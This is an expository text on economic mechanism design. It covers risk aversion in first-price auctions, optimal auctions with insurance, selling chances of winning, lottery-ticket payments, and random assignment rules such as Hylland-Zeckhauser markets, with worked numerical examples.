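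Risk aversion is one explanation for overbidding, and some experiments support it directly. Füllbrunn, Janssen and Weitzel (2019), in *Risk aversion and overbidding in first price sealed bid auctions*, varied the mix of risk attitudes in their auctions and found a significant relationship between risk aversion and overbidding. In *First Price Auctions, Lotteries, And Risk Preferences Across Institutions*, the same people took part in an auction and chose between lotteries, and the two estimates of their risk aversion were correlated. But Mark Isaac and Duncan James found in 2000 that many people who seem risk-averse in first-price auctions seem to like risk when they name a selling price for a lottery, and a stable utility function can't explain both.

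Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, tested a common theory that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Their 208 subjects bid against a computer that drew its bid at random between 100 and a known ceiling. Everyone faced a ceiling of 300 in one auction and 400 or 500 in another, with the same six values between 226 and 500.

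- A risk-neutral person bids halfway between 100 and their value. This is never more than 300, so the ceiling makes no difference.
- A risk-averse person may want to bid more than 300. With ρ = 1/2 and a value of 500, the best bid is about 367 under a high ceiling, but only 300 under the low one, because 300 already wins for certain.
- A person who underweights large chances will pay extra to turn a good chance into near certainty. A bid just below 300 does so only under the low ceiling, so for some values this person bids less when the ceiling is higher.

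Haruvy and colleagues counted a person as fitting a theory if no more than two pairs of that person's bids contradicted it. By this test, 43 people fitted risk aversion and 65 fitted distorted probabilities, including 21 who fitted both. Another 19 made the same bids under both ceilings, and the other 102 fitted none of these patterns. At the four highest values, the most common behaviour was to bid less than 300 under the low ceiling and a larger amount under the high one, which contradicts both theories. Haruvy and colleagues suggest that the low ceiling may have acted as an anchor that pulled bids down.

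The stakes were tiny, since 100 points were worth 10 cents. The experiment also couldn't separate risk aversion from a distortion of probabilities that turns p into p², because both predict the same bids under every ceiling.

### Evidence from timber sales

In field data, researchers don't know buyers' values. Suppose bids in auctions with two buyers are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3. These bids could come from risk-averse buyers with ρ = 1/2 and values of up to 1, or from risk-neutral buyers with values of up to 4/3.

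Data from ascending auctions can help in estimating risk aversion, because buyers who know their own values stay in until the price reaches their value, whatever their attitude to risk. Lu and Perrigne (2008), in *Estimating risk aversion from ascending and sealed-bid auctions*, use data from both ascending and sealed-bid timber sales to estimate buyers' utility.

A change in the number of buyers can also help. In the example, a third buyer would raise the highest possible bid to 0.80 if the buyers are risk-averse and to 0.89 if they are risk-neutral. *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* uses such variation in US Forest Service timber auctions, together with the several bids in each auction. If all the bids for one tract are high, the timber was probably better in some way that bidders could see but the data don't record. Once the estimates allow for such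 differences, the bidders turn out to be risk-neutral. Without that correction, the researchers would have rejected risk neutrality.

Pease and Whitmeyer note that field studies commonly find substantial risk aversion. The timber result gives reason to doubt these estimates if they ignore unrecorded differences between the objects. Variation in the number of buyers isn't enough to tell whether bids reflect risk aversion or distorted probabilities, because a buyer who treats a probability p of winning as p² bids like one with ρ = 1/2 against any number of rivals.

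### Using risk to separate buyers

Eric Maskin and John Riley (1984) and Steven Matthews (1983) asked which auction raises the most revenue from risk-averse buyers who maximize expected utility. The seller can charge such buyers for insurance. But the seller also benefits from exposing buyers with low values to risk, because this discourages buyers with high values from imitating them.

Suppose a single buyer is equally likely to value an object at £100 or £200, and has constant absolute risk aversion of r = 0.01. A fixed price of £100 always sells the object, and a fixed price of £200 sells it half the time, so both raise £100 on average. The seller could instead offer the object for certain at a high price, with a 50% chance of getting it as the alternative:

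| Terms of the 50% chance | Average payment from a £100 buyer | Price that a £200 buyer would pay for certainty | Average revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A winner pays £100 and a loser pays nothing | £50 | £162 | £106 |
| A winner pays £57 and a loser pays £30 | £43.50 | £177 | £110 |

Under both sets of terms, a £100 buyer is about as well off as if they had stayed away. If losers pay nothing, a £200 buyer who took the 50% chance would gain either £100 or nothing, which is worth £38 to them. If losers pay £30, the same buyer would either gain £143 or lose £30, which is worth only £23. The seller can therefore charge the £200 buyer £15 more for certainty, but has to compensate the £100 buyer for the risk with a discount that costs £6.50 on average.

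In this example, the seller can always earn more by imposing a little risk. This is because, for small risks, the compensation grows with the square of the risk, while the extra amount the seller can charge a £200 buyer grows in proportion to the risk.

For buyers with constant absolute risk aversion, Matthews found that the best design resembles a modified first-price auction. Bidders with low values pay an entry fee, and the seller offers bidders with high values partial insurance against losing. Maskin and Riley allowed more general utility functions and showed that full insurance is not always optimal and that a second-price auction is generally not the best choice.

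The best auction depends heavily on buyers' exact preferences, which a seller rarely knows. *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) therefore looks for realistic auctions that come close to the best revenue without relying on a particular distribution of preferences. It finds that a second-price auction can raise far less than the best revenue when buyers' utility rises in a straight line up to some gain and is flat beyond it. Suppose a buyer values an object at £100 but doesn't care about gains above £10. If the best rival bid is £20, the buyer pays £20 and gains £80, of which £70 is worth nothing to them.

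### Constant risk aversion without expected utility

Expected utility does not easily explain why people are cautious about small sums. A person with £1,000 and utility √x would value an equal chance of winning £100 or nothing at about £49.40, close to its average of £50. Yet many people buy expensive insurance against moderate losses.

In *Optimal Auctions*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues (2022) therefore drop expected utility and assume constant risk aversion. This means that a person's preference between two lotteries stays the same when every outcome of both rises by the same sum or is multiplied by the same positive number. Under expected utility, only risk-neutral people have such preferences, but several other theories allow risk-averse people to have them, including versions of loss aversion and disappointment aversion.

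The important feature of these preferences for revenue is the function g(p), the certainty equivalent of a p chance of £1. A risk-neutral buyer has g(p) = p. If g(p) = p², a 50% chance of £100 is worth £25 to the buyer, however rich they are. The cost of a small risk is then proportional to its size rather than to its square, so buyers will pay a worthwhile amount to avoid even small risks.

Gershkov and colleagues derive the highest possible revenue for any given chances of winning. Write Q(θ) for the chance that a buyer with value θ wins:

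1. The seller can replace any auction with one that fully insures honest buyers, so that a buyer with value θ ends up with the same net gain V(θ) whether they win or lose. If V(θ) equals the buyer's certainty equivalent in the original auction, the buyer is as well off as before, and the risk-neutral seller keeps what the buyer would have paid to avoid the risk.
2. A buyer with value θ who reports a slightly lower value s gets V(s) for certain, plus a Q(s) chance of an extra θ − s. The extra chance is worth (θ − s)g(Q(s)) to them. To make honesty worthwhile, V must therefore rise at a rate of at least g(Q).
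3. The seller earns most by starting V at zero and letting it rise at exactly that rate.

The revenue from each buyer is then the average, over possible values θ, of

θQ(θ) − [(1 − F(θ))/f(θ)] g(Q(θ)),

where F(θ) is the probability of a value below θ and f(θ) is the density at θ. The subtracted term is the gain that the seller must leave to buyers with higher values. With g(Q) = Q, this is Myerson's formula.

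Revenue equivalence also fails among auctions that fully insure risk-averse buyers. A buyer who exaggerates their value risks a loss, so V can rise at any rate from g(Q) to 1 − g(1 − Q) without giving buyers a reason to lie. If g(p) = p² and Q = 1/2, the rate can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, whereas under risk neutrality it must be 0.50.

### What the formula recommends

Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is spread evenly between £0 and £100, and g(p) = p². The best fixed price is £50, which raises £25 on average. Under the optimal design:

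- A buyer with a value above £66.67 gets the object for certain and pays £54.93.
- A buyer with a lower value gets it with some probability. If the value is £50, for example, the probability is 50%, and the buyer pays £47.16 after winning and receives £2.84 after losing.

Average revenue is £27.47. The buyer with a value of £50 bears no risk, because they gain £2.84 whether they win or lose. But a buyer with a higher value who imitated them would gain more by winning than by losing. That buyer would face a risk, and so is willing to pay more for certainty.

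With several similar buyers, Gershkov and colleagues find that the object goes to the highest bidder if that bidder's value is high enough. Buyers with values in a middle range have a reduced chance of winning, and those with lower values have none. With three buyers and g(p) = (p + p²)/2, the middle range runs only from £33.33 to £39.70, whereas risk-neutral buyers would face a single cut-off of £50. The range shrinks with more buyers, and revenue increases as buyers become more risk-averse.

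These recommendations are wrong for buyers who maximize expected utility with a smooth utility function. If values vary continuously, such buyers consider imitating someone whose value is slightly lower, and the risk of doing so barely reduces their expected utility. Gershkov and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, full insurance then raises no more revenue than the best second-price auction. In the example with values of £100 and £200, the insured 50% chance beat a fixed price only because no values between the two were possible.

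Full insurance also requires payments to losers, which breaks the no-subsidy requirement. The seller must be willing to keep the object and pay every bidder when all the values fall in the middle range. Gershkov and colleagues suggest that legal and budget constraints may explain why sellers rarely offer full insurance. Some auctions pay a premium to one or more of the highest losing bidders, though usually for other reasons.

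### Buyers with different attitudes to risk

Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, extend the design to buyers who differ in their risk aversion and in the distribution of their values. Raising the winning chance x of buyer i at value θ changes revenue at the rate

θ − [(1 − F_i(θ))/f_i(θ)] g_i′(x).

The seller should give the object to the buyer with the highest marginal revenue. When buyers are risk-neutral, g_i′ is 1 and a buyer's marginal revenue depends only on their value. Otherwise it also depends on their chance of winning, which in turn depends on when the other buyers win. Andreyanov and colleagues solve this circular problem by working down from the highest values and keeping the marginal revenues of competing buyers equal at each step. Their method requires conditions that extend Myerson's. If the seller sometimes keeps the object, it also requires conditions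 on how revenue varies with the chance of winning.

In one of their examples, two risk-neutral buyers compete with a risk-averse buyer who has g(p) = p². If all three values are spread evenly between £0 and £100, the optimal chances of winning are:

| Buyer's value | Each risk-neutral buyer | Risk-averse buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £40 | 0% | 28% |
| £60 | 32% | 41% |
| £90 | 83% | 76% |

The auction favours the risk-averse buyer at values below about £71 and the risk-neutral buyers above that. When the risk-averse buyer's chance of winning is small, the seller can raise it slightly without losing much revenue from higher values. A buyer with the same preferences and a higher value puts little weight on small chances, so the increase hardly tempts them to bid as if their value were lower. Once the chance exceeds 50%, g′(x) = 2x is greater than 1, and a further increase costs the seller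 more than it would for a risk-neutral buyer with the same value.

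## Using probabilities as goods and as payment

The optimal auctions for risk-averse buyers use lotteries to separate buyers with high values from buyers with low ones. When buyers have income effects, a seller can gain from selling chances even if everyone's preferences are known. Suppose that a buyer who gets an object with probability q and pays p has expected utility 16q − p². This buyer would pay at most £4 for the object, but up to √8, or about £2.83, for a half chance of getting it, paid whether they win or lose. Two such buyers, each with a half chance, would therefore pay about £5.66 in total, which is more than either would pay for the object outright.

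With nine buyers and equal chances, each would pay £1.33 and the seller would collect £12. The total rises because the disutility of paying is convex, which means that many small payments cause less disutility than one large payment adding up to the same amount.

### Why a chance can sell for more than its share

Let k be the most a buyer would pay for an object. Baisa (2017), in *Auction design without quasilinear preferences*, shows that the buyer would pay more than k/2 on average for a half chance of getting it whenever they have a positive income effect and an extra pound matters less to them the more money they have. The buyer is indifferent between buying at k and going without, so a coin toss between the two, with an average payment of k/2, is just as good. A positive income effect means that a pound matters more to the buyer when they have the object and have paid k than when they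 have no object and have paid nothing. They would therefore prefer to pay a little less after winning and the same amount more after losing. This change makes them better off at the same average payment, so they would be willing to pay more than k/2 on average.

In one of Baisa's examples, a buyer has £100. Their utility is √m, where m is the money they have left, plus 4 if they get the object. They would pay up to £64 for the object, since 4 + √36 = √100. If chances of getting it cost 64p per percentage point, the buyer would want a 56% chance. They would still buy a small chance at any price below 80p per percentage point.

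Lotteries also change which outcomes are efficient. If two such buyers compete in a second-price auction, both bid £64 and end up with a utility of 10. If each instead pays £32 for a half chance of getting the object, each has an expected utility of 2 + √68, or about 10.25, and the seller still gets £64. The second-price auction is therefore efficient for all preferences only when compared with outcomes that involve no lottery.

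### An auction for probabilities

A seller could simply offer raffle tickets at a fixed price, but would need to know a good deal about demand to set it. Baisa's mechanism finds the price from the bids, by treating the probability of winning as a divisible good with a total supply of 1:

1. Each bidder reports their preferences and a demand curve, which gives the chance they want at each price per unit of probability.
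2. The seller finds the lowest price at which these chances add up to 1. Each bidder wins with the probability they asked for at that price.
3. Bidders pay for each bit of probability the price at which their rivals would have given it up, as in a Vickrey auction of a divisible good. This determines each bidder's average payment.
4. The seller divides that average between winning and losing in the way the bidder likes best. If utility is value minus a convex cost of money, the bidder pays the same in both cases.

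The buyers with utility 16q − p² would each want a chance of 8/p² at a price of p per unit. With two of them, the chances add up to 1 at a price of £4, and each wins half the time. But each would start to give up probability at £2.83, so the rival pays between £2.83 and £4 per unit, which comes to £1.66 for the half chance. Here is the revenue if everyone reports honestly:

| Number of buyers | Auction of probabilities | Second-price auction |
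| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | £3.31 | £4 |
| 3 | £4.40 | £4 |
| 10 | £8.71 | £4 |

Honest reporting is not a dominant strategy, because bidders have the same reason to overstate their demand as in a Vickrey auction of several units. Baisa proves that they never gain by understating it, so the seller can expect at least the revenue that honest reports would bring.

His main revenue result assumes that bidders' preferences are independent draws from the same distribution, which may depend on a general state of demand that nobody observes. Each state has a highest price at which some possible bidder would still want a chance of winning. The average of these prices across states is a ceiling on the revenue of any auction that bidders join voluntarily. Revenue from the auction of probabilities approaches this ceiling as the number of bidders grows. If ties don't occur in equilibrium, revenue from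 first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, with or without reserve prices and entry fees, stays below the ceiling by at least a fixed amount, however many bidders there are.

In Baisa's simulation, bidders' values are spread evenly between 5 and 15, and a bidder who borrows m pays interest at a rate of m/100. The auction of probabilities raises more than first-price and second-price auctions with as few as four bidders. With 21 or more, it raises more on average than any bidder would pay for the whole object.

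The main practical objection is that losers pay. Taking part is worthwhile before the draw, but most bidders end up with less money and no object, so the auction isn't individually rational in the sense used for the earlier rules. Baisa's efficiency result also covers only bidders who know one another's preferences. In that case, every equilibrium in which nobody uses a dominated strategy is efficient, provided that the reported demand curves have no flat or vertical stretches.

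### Efficient trade between two people

Lotteries can also overcome an impossibility result. Suppose a seller values an object at £40 and a buyer values it at £60, and each knows only their own value. To make honesty a dominant strategy, Vickrey payments would charge the buyer £40 and give the seller £60, so somebody else would have to supply £20. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no individually rational rule can always be efficient without an outside subsidy, even if honesty only has to be best on average. Their result assumes that utility is linear, that values come from a continuous range, and that either person might have the higher value.

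*Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) shows that the result depends on linear utility. In its simplest example, a person's utility is the amount of money they have, multiplied by 1 + θ if they also have the object. Each person's θ is private and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller has £30 and the buyer £60. They put the object and all £90 into a pot, and one of them wins everything. The seller wins with probability 1/3 and the buyer with 2/3, in proportion to the money they put in.

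- A seller with θ = 0.5 has a utility of 1.5 × 30 = 45 without trade, and 1/3 × 1.5 × 90 = 45 on average from the lottery.
- A buyer with θ = 0.8 has a utility of 60 without trade, and 2/3 × 1.8 × 90 = 108 on average from the lottery.

The lottery requires no reports, so nobody can lie. It is efficient because money is worth more to whoever has the object, which makes any outcome that separates the money from the object wasteful. For instance, suppose the seller kept the object and £45, and the buyer had the other £45. If each instead had a half chance of getting the object and all the money, the seller would do equally well and the buyer would do 1.8 times as well.

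This is an extreme case, since few people would stake all their money on a draw. In a more typical example, utility is the logarithm of money, plus θ for the person with the object. Efficiency then requires each person to have the same amount of money whether or not they get the object. If the seller's θ is c and the buyer's is v, the seller should have a share v/(c + v) of the money. A seller who exaggerates c therefore gets less money, but in return the rule gives them a better chance of keeping the object. Garratt and Pycia choose this chance so that, on average over the other person's possible types, reporting honestly is best for both people.

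Garratt and Pycia's general theorem assumes a positive income effect, declining marginal utility of money and some conditions on how private information affects utility. For every initial division of the money except one, an efficient rule exists if people's private information doesn't affect their utility too much. In the 2023 version of the paper, they also find that efficient trade is possible if risk aversion or income effects are large enough.

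The rule doesn't usually meet the stricter standard of strategy-proofness. Garratt and Pycia show that honesty can generally be best only on average, and the scope for efficient trade shrinks as utility gets closer to linear in money. A designer would also have to know how utility depends on money, because this determines both the efficient division of the money and the right probabilities.

### Paying in lottery tickets

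In these examples, people pay money for chances, but a designer can also use chances as the currency. An expected-utility maximizer's utility is linear in the probability of winning a fixed prize, whether or not it is linear in money. So if people pay with chances to win such a prize, their payments should affect their utility linearly.

Suppose that a firm gives each employee 100 tickets and lets them bid for parking spaces. Each ticket gives a 0.1% chance of winning a holiday. An employee who gets space a and keeps enough tickets for a probability q of winning has expected utility

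u(a) + q × d(a),

where d(a) is how much the holiday would add to their utility if they had space a. This is always linear in q. If d(a) is the same for every space, which seems reasonable for a holiday, preferences are quasi-linear in tickets and the Vickrey rule works. If the prize were a car, d(a) would depend on the space, and the usual problems would return.

The scheme also requires the firm to keep the tickets that people spend, even if that means nobody wins a holiday. If it always drew a winner from the remaining tickets, one employee's spending would raise the others' chances. Employees must have enough tickets to express what a space is worth to them, since otherwise the tickets act as a fixed budget.

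Experimenters were using this method long before anyone proposed it for parking, because it should remove the effects of risk aversion. In a two-person first-price auction, for instance, paying profits in tickets should lower the bids of buyers with square-root utility from two-thirds of their value to half. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* explains that experimenters can also use the method to make people act as if they were risk-averse or liked risk. For example, if the chance of winning the prize is the square root of a person's score, they should treat the score as someone with square-root utility treats money.

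People paid in lottery tickets don't reliably behave as if they were risk neutral. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), in *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, paid one group of subjects in money and another in lottery tickets for choosing between lotteries and valuing them. The group paid in tickets departed significantly further from risk neutrality. The difference was larger when subjects had easy access to the expected values of the options.

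A later experiment, *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, used a simpler design that didn't rely on equilibrium behaviour in a game. Its subjects were generally risk-averse about money, and paying them in lottery tickets produced a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. But *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (2021) tested the method with two standard measures of risk aversion and found that, depending on the task, fewer than half of the participants behaved as if risk-neutral.

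These findings are compatible, because a group can move towards risk neutrality without most of its members reaching it. But they mean a designer shouldn't count on tickets to make utility linear. The theory requires people to treat a chance of a chance as a single probability and to weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Someone who treats a probability p as if it were p² fails the second requirement, and many people's bids in first-price auctions are consistent with this.

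### Paying with a chance of losing the object

Another way to charge people without money is to take away what they would have received with some probability. Suppose that an assignment would give a person an expected utility of U, and that getting nothing has a utility of zero. If they keep their share only with probability f, their expected utility is fU, and

ln(fU) = ln U − (−ln f).

This has the form of a value minus a payment. The value is ln U, and the payment, −ln f, is zero when f = 1 and rises as f falls. So one can run the Vickrey rule on logarithms:

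1. Choose the assignment, possibly a random one, with the largest sum of logarithms. This is the assignment with the largest product of expected utilities.
2. Charge each person the loss that their presence causes the others, measured in logarithms.
3. Convert the charge into a probability. Person i keeps their share with probability

f_i = (product of the others' utilities with i present) / (product of the others' utilities without i).

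In *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) introduced this rule for dividing goods such as computing time among teams within a company. In their version, each person keeps a fraction f of their bundle, and the rest goes unused. In *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019) restated the rule for people who each get at most one object.

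Suppose that person 1 values objects a and b at 8 and 4, and person 2 values them at 6 and 5. The product of their utilities is 8 × 5 = 40 if person 1 gets a and person 2 gets b, and 4 × 6 = 24 if they swap. No lottery between the two assignments gives a higher product than 40. Without person 1, person 2 would get a and have a utility of 6 instead of 5, so person 1 gets a with probability 5/6 and otherwise gets nothing. Without person 2, person 1 would still get a, so person 2 gets b for certain.

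The table shows what each person could get by changing their report:

| Person and object | Other person's utility | Chance of keeping it | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gets a | 5 | 5/6 | 6.67 |
| 1 gets b | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 gets b | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 gets a | 4 | 1/2 | 3 |

Honesty is a dominant strategy, as in a Vickrey auction with money, because each person's expected utility after the charge is the product of everyone's utilities divided by a number they can't influence. The scale of people's utilities doesn't matter. If person 1 reported 80 and 40 instead of 8 and 4, every product would be ten times as large, but the assignment and the charges would stay the same. This avoids the problem of comparing utilities between people who value a pound differently, which arises under the Vickrey rule.

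The zero point does matter, because if going without an object had nonzero utility, utility after the charge would no longer be the product of f and U, and taking the logarithm would not separate them.

### How much the rule guarantees and wastes

Cole and colleagues prove that nobody's expected utility falls below 1/e, or about 37%, of what the product-maximizing assignment would give them without any charges. At that assignment, no change can make people's percentage gains add up to more than zero. If person i leaves, i loses 100%, so the others' percentage gains add up to at most 100%. The product of the others' utilities then grows the most if they all gain equally, which with n people multiplies it by

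(1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1).

This number is 2 for two people and 2.25 for three, and it approaches e as n grows. Person i's chance of keeping their share is at least 1 divided by this number.

The worst case is a single object that everyone wants. With two people, the product is largest when each has a half chance. Each would get the object for certain if the other left, so each keeps their share only half the time and ends up with a 25% chance. The object goes unused half the time with two people and about 63% of the time with many. Everyone would be better off with a fair draw, so the rule is inefficient, although a company might find another use for computing time that its teams give up.

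Some loss is unavoidable if the designer wants to guarantee everyone a fixed share of the same benchmark. For divisible goods whose values add up, Cole and colleagues show that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee each of n people more than (n + 1)/(2n) of it. The limit is 75% for two people and approaches 50% as n grows.

They get much closer to the benchmark when many people want every good. Their example is the sale of 1,491 state-owned firms in Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s, in which citizens bid for shares with vouchers that cost them about $35. Suppose that each person has one token and spends it all on a single good. At a price of p_j tokens for the whole of good j, they get a share 1/p_j, which is worth v_j/p_j to them. The best good is therefore the one with the largest

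ln v_j − ln p_j.

Taking logarithms turns this back into the sale of one object per person, where the lowest equilibrium prices make honesty a dominant strategy. The only waste comes from rounding. For example, at a price of 3.5, three people can each have 2/7 of a good, which leaves 1/7 unused. If every good would have a price of at least k tokens in an ordinary market with equal budgets, each person gets at least k/(k + 1) of the benchmark, which is over 90% when k is 10.

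### When everyone must get an object

Throwing away probability is hard to defend in public housing, because it would leave homes empty while families are homeless. Abebe and colleagues therefore adapt the rule for n people and n houses. They pick half of the people at random and run the rule on half of the available probability, using a random house instead of nothing as the zero point. Each person in this group gets the probabilities the rule assigns them, plus enough chance of a random house to bring their total to 1. The procedure repeats with the remaining people and probabilities. A person's report affects only the round in which they are picked, so they have no reason to lie.

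As a result, the share of the benchmark that the rule guarantees each person is no longer fixed. It falls as n grows, though more slowly than any power of n. Rules that use only people's rankings do much worse. A common one lets people choose in a random order. Suppose that one of ten people can use only house 1, while each of the others slightly prefers house 1 to a house that nobody else wants. Whoever chooses first takes house 1, so the person who needs it gets it only 10% of the time. The benchmark almost always gives it to them.

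### Artificial budgets

If the designer cares more about efficiency and fairness than about strategy-proofness, no probability has to go to waste. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979 that people buy chances with artificial money that has no other use:

1. Everyone gets the same number of tokens.
2. Each object has a price for a full unit of probability, and at least one object is free.
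3. Everyone buys the best lottery they can afford, with chances that add up to 1. If several are equally good, they take the cheapest.
4. The prices are such that the total demand for each object is exactly 1.

Suppose that each of three people has one token, and their values are:

| Person | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Prices of 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c clear the market. Persons 1 and 2 each buy a half chance of a and a half chance of c, and person 3 buys b. Their expected utilities are 5, 5 and 8. All three rank the objects the same way, so if they chose in random order, each would have an equal chance of each object, and their expected utilities would be only 4, 4 and 6.

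Nobody envies anyone else, because with equal budgets everyone could have bought anyone else's lottery. The outcome is also efficient. If another assignment made someone better off and nobody worse off, anyone who gained would have a lottery that cost more than their budget, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new lottery would cost at least as much as their old one, or they would have bought something cheaper or better. The total cost would then be higher, which is impossible because people would still be sharing the same objects at the same prices.

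But people can gain by lying. If person 3 claims to value b at only 4, they will no longer spend a whole token on it. The market then clears only at prices of 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Persons 1 and 2 now buy a little of b, and person 3 gets b with probability 3/4 and a with probability 1/4. By person 3's true values, this is worth 8.5, compared with 8 from reporting honestly. These prices also clear the market for the honest reports, so choosing a different equilibrium there would prevent this particular lie, but no choice of equilibrium prevents every lie. Abebe and colleagues cite a 1990 theorem by Lin Zhou that no rule for assigning objects without money can be strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric. They add that the incentive to lie in this market is especially strong when few people take part.

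### Markets for chances without expected utility

Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that people maximize expected utility, which the experiments with lottery tickets give some reason to doubt. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, show how much of Hylland and Zeckhauser's result holds without this assumption. They assume only that people's preferences between lotteries are continuous and convex. Convexity means, roughly, that if two lotteries are both at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them. Preferences need not be transitive, so a person may prefer x to y and y to z without preferring x to z.

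Market-clearing prices still exist, and with equal budgets nobody envies anybody else. But the resulting assignment is efficient only in the weak sense that no other assignment makes everyone better off. In one of Becker and colleagues' examples, persons 1 and 2 prefer a to b and b to c. Person 3 prefers b to a and a to c but is indifferent between b and c. In a market equilibrium, person 3 gets b or c with equal chance, and the other two share the rest equally. Person 3 finds that lottery as good as every other lottery. Giving person 3 c for certain would therefore do them no harm, and persons 1 and 2 would always get a or b instead of sometimes getting c. Becker and colleagues prove that no assignment is both efficient and envy-free for these three people.

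Person 3's intransitive ranking of the objects causes the problem. Becker and colleagues study preferences in which a number measures how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another, and is linear in each lottery's probabilities. Expected utility is a special case. Within this class, if everyone ranks the sure objects transitively, an equilibrium in which people buy the cheapest of their best lotteries is both efficient and envy-free. Without transitivity, one can still find an efficient assignment with arbitrarily little envy.

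The class includes people who prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better object. A designer needs only people's rankings to apply this criterion. Under probabilistic serial, a popular rule, everyone collects probability from their favourite remaining object at the same speed. Becker and colleagues cite simulations with random rankings in which, by this criterion, another assignment would have been better for every person in more than a quarter of cases with four people and over 90% with seven. The market with artificial budgets avoids this problem.

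Convexity still excludes some plausible behaviour. For example, someone may treat a probability p as if it were p², and gain as much from moving from c to b as from b to a. This person would find b for certain as good as a 71% chance of a and a 29% chance of c, but would like a coin toss between these two options less than either one. Becker and colleagues' existence theorem doesn't cover a market with such people.
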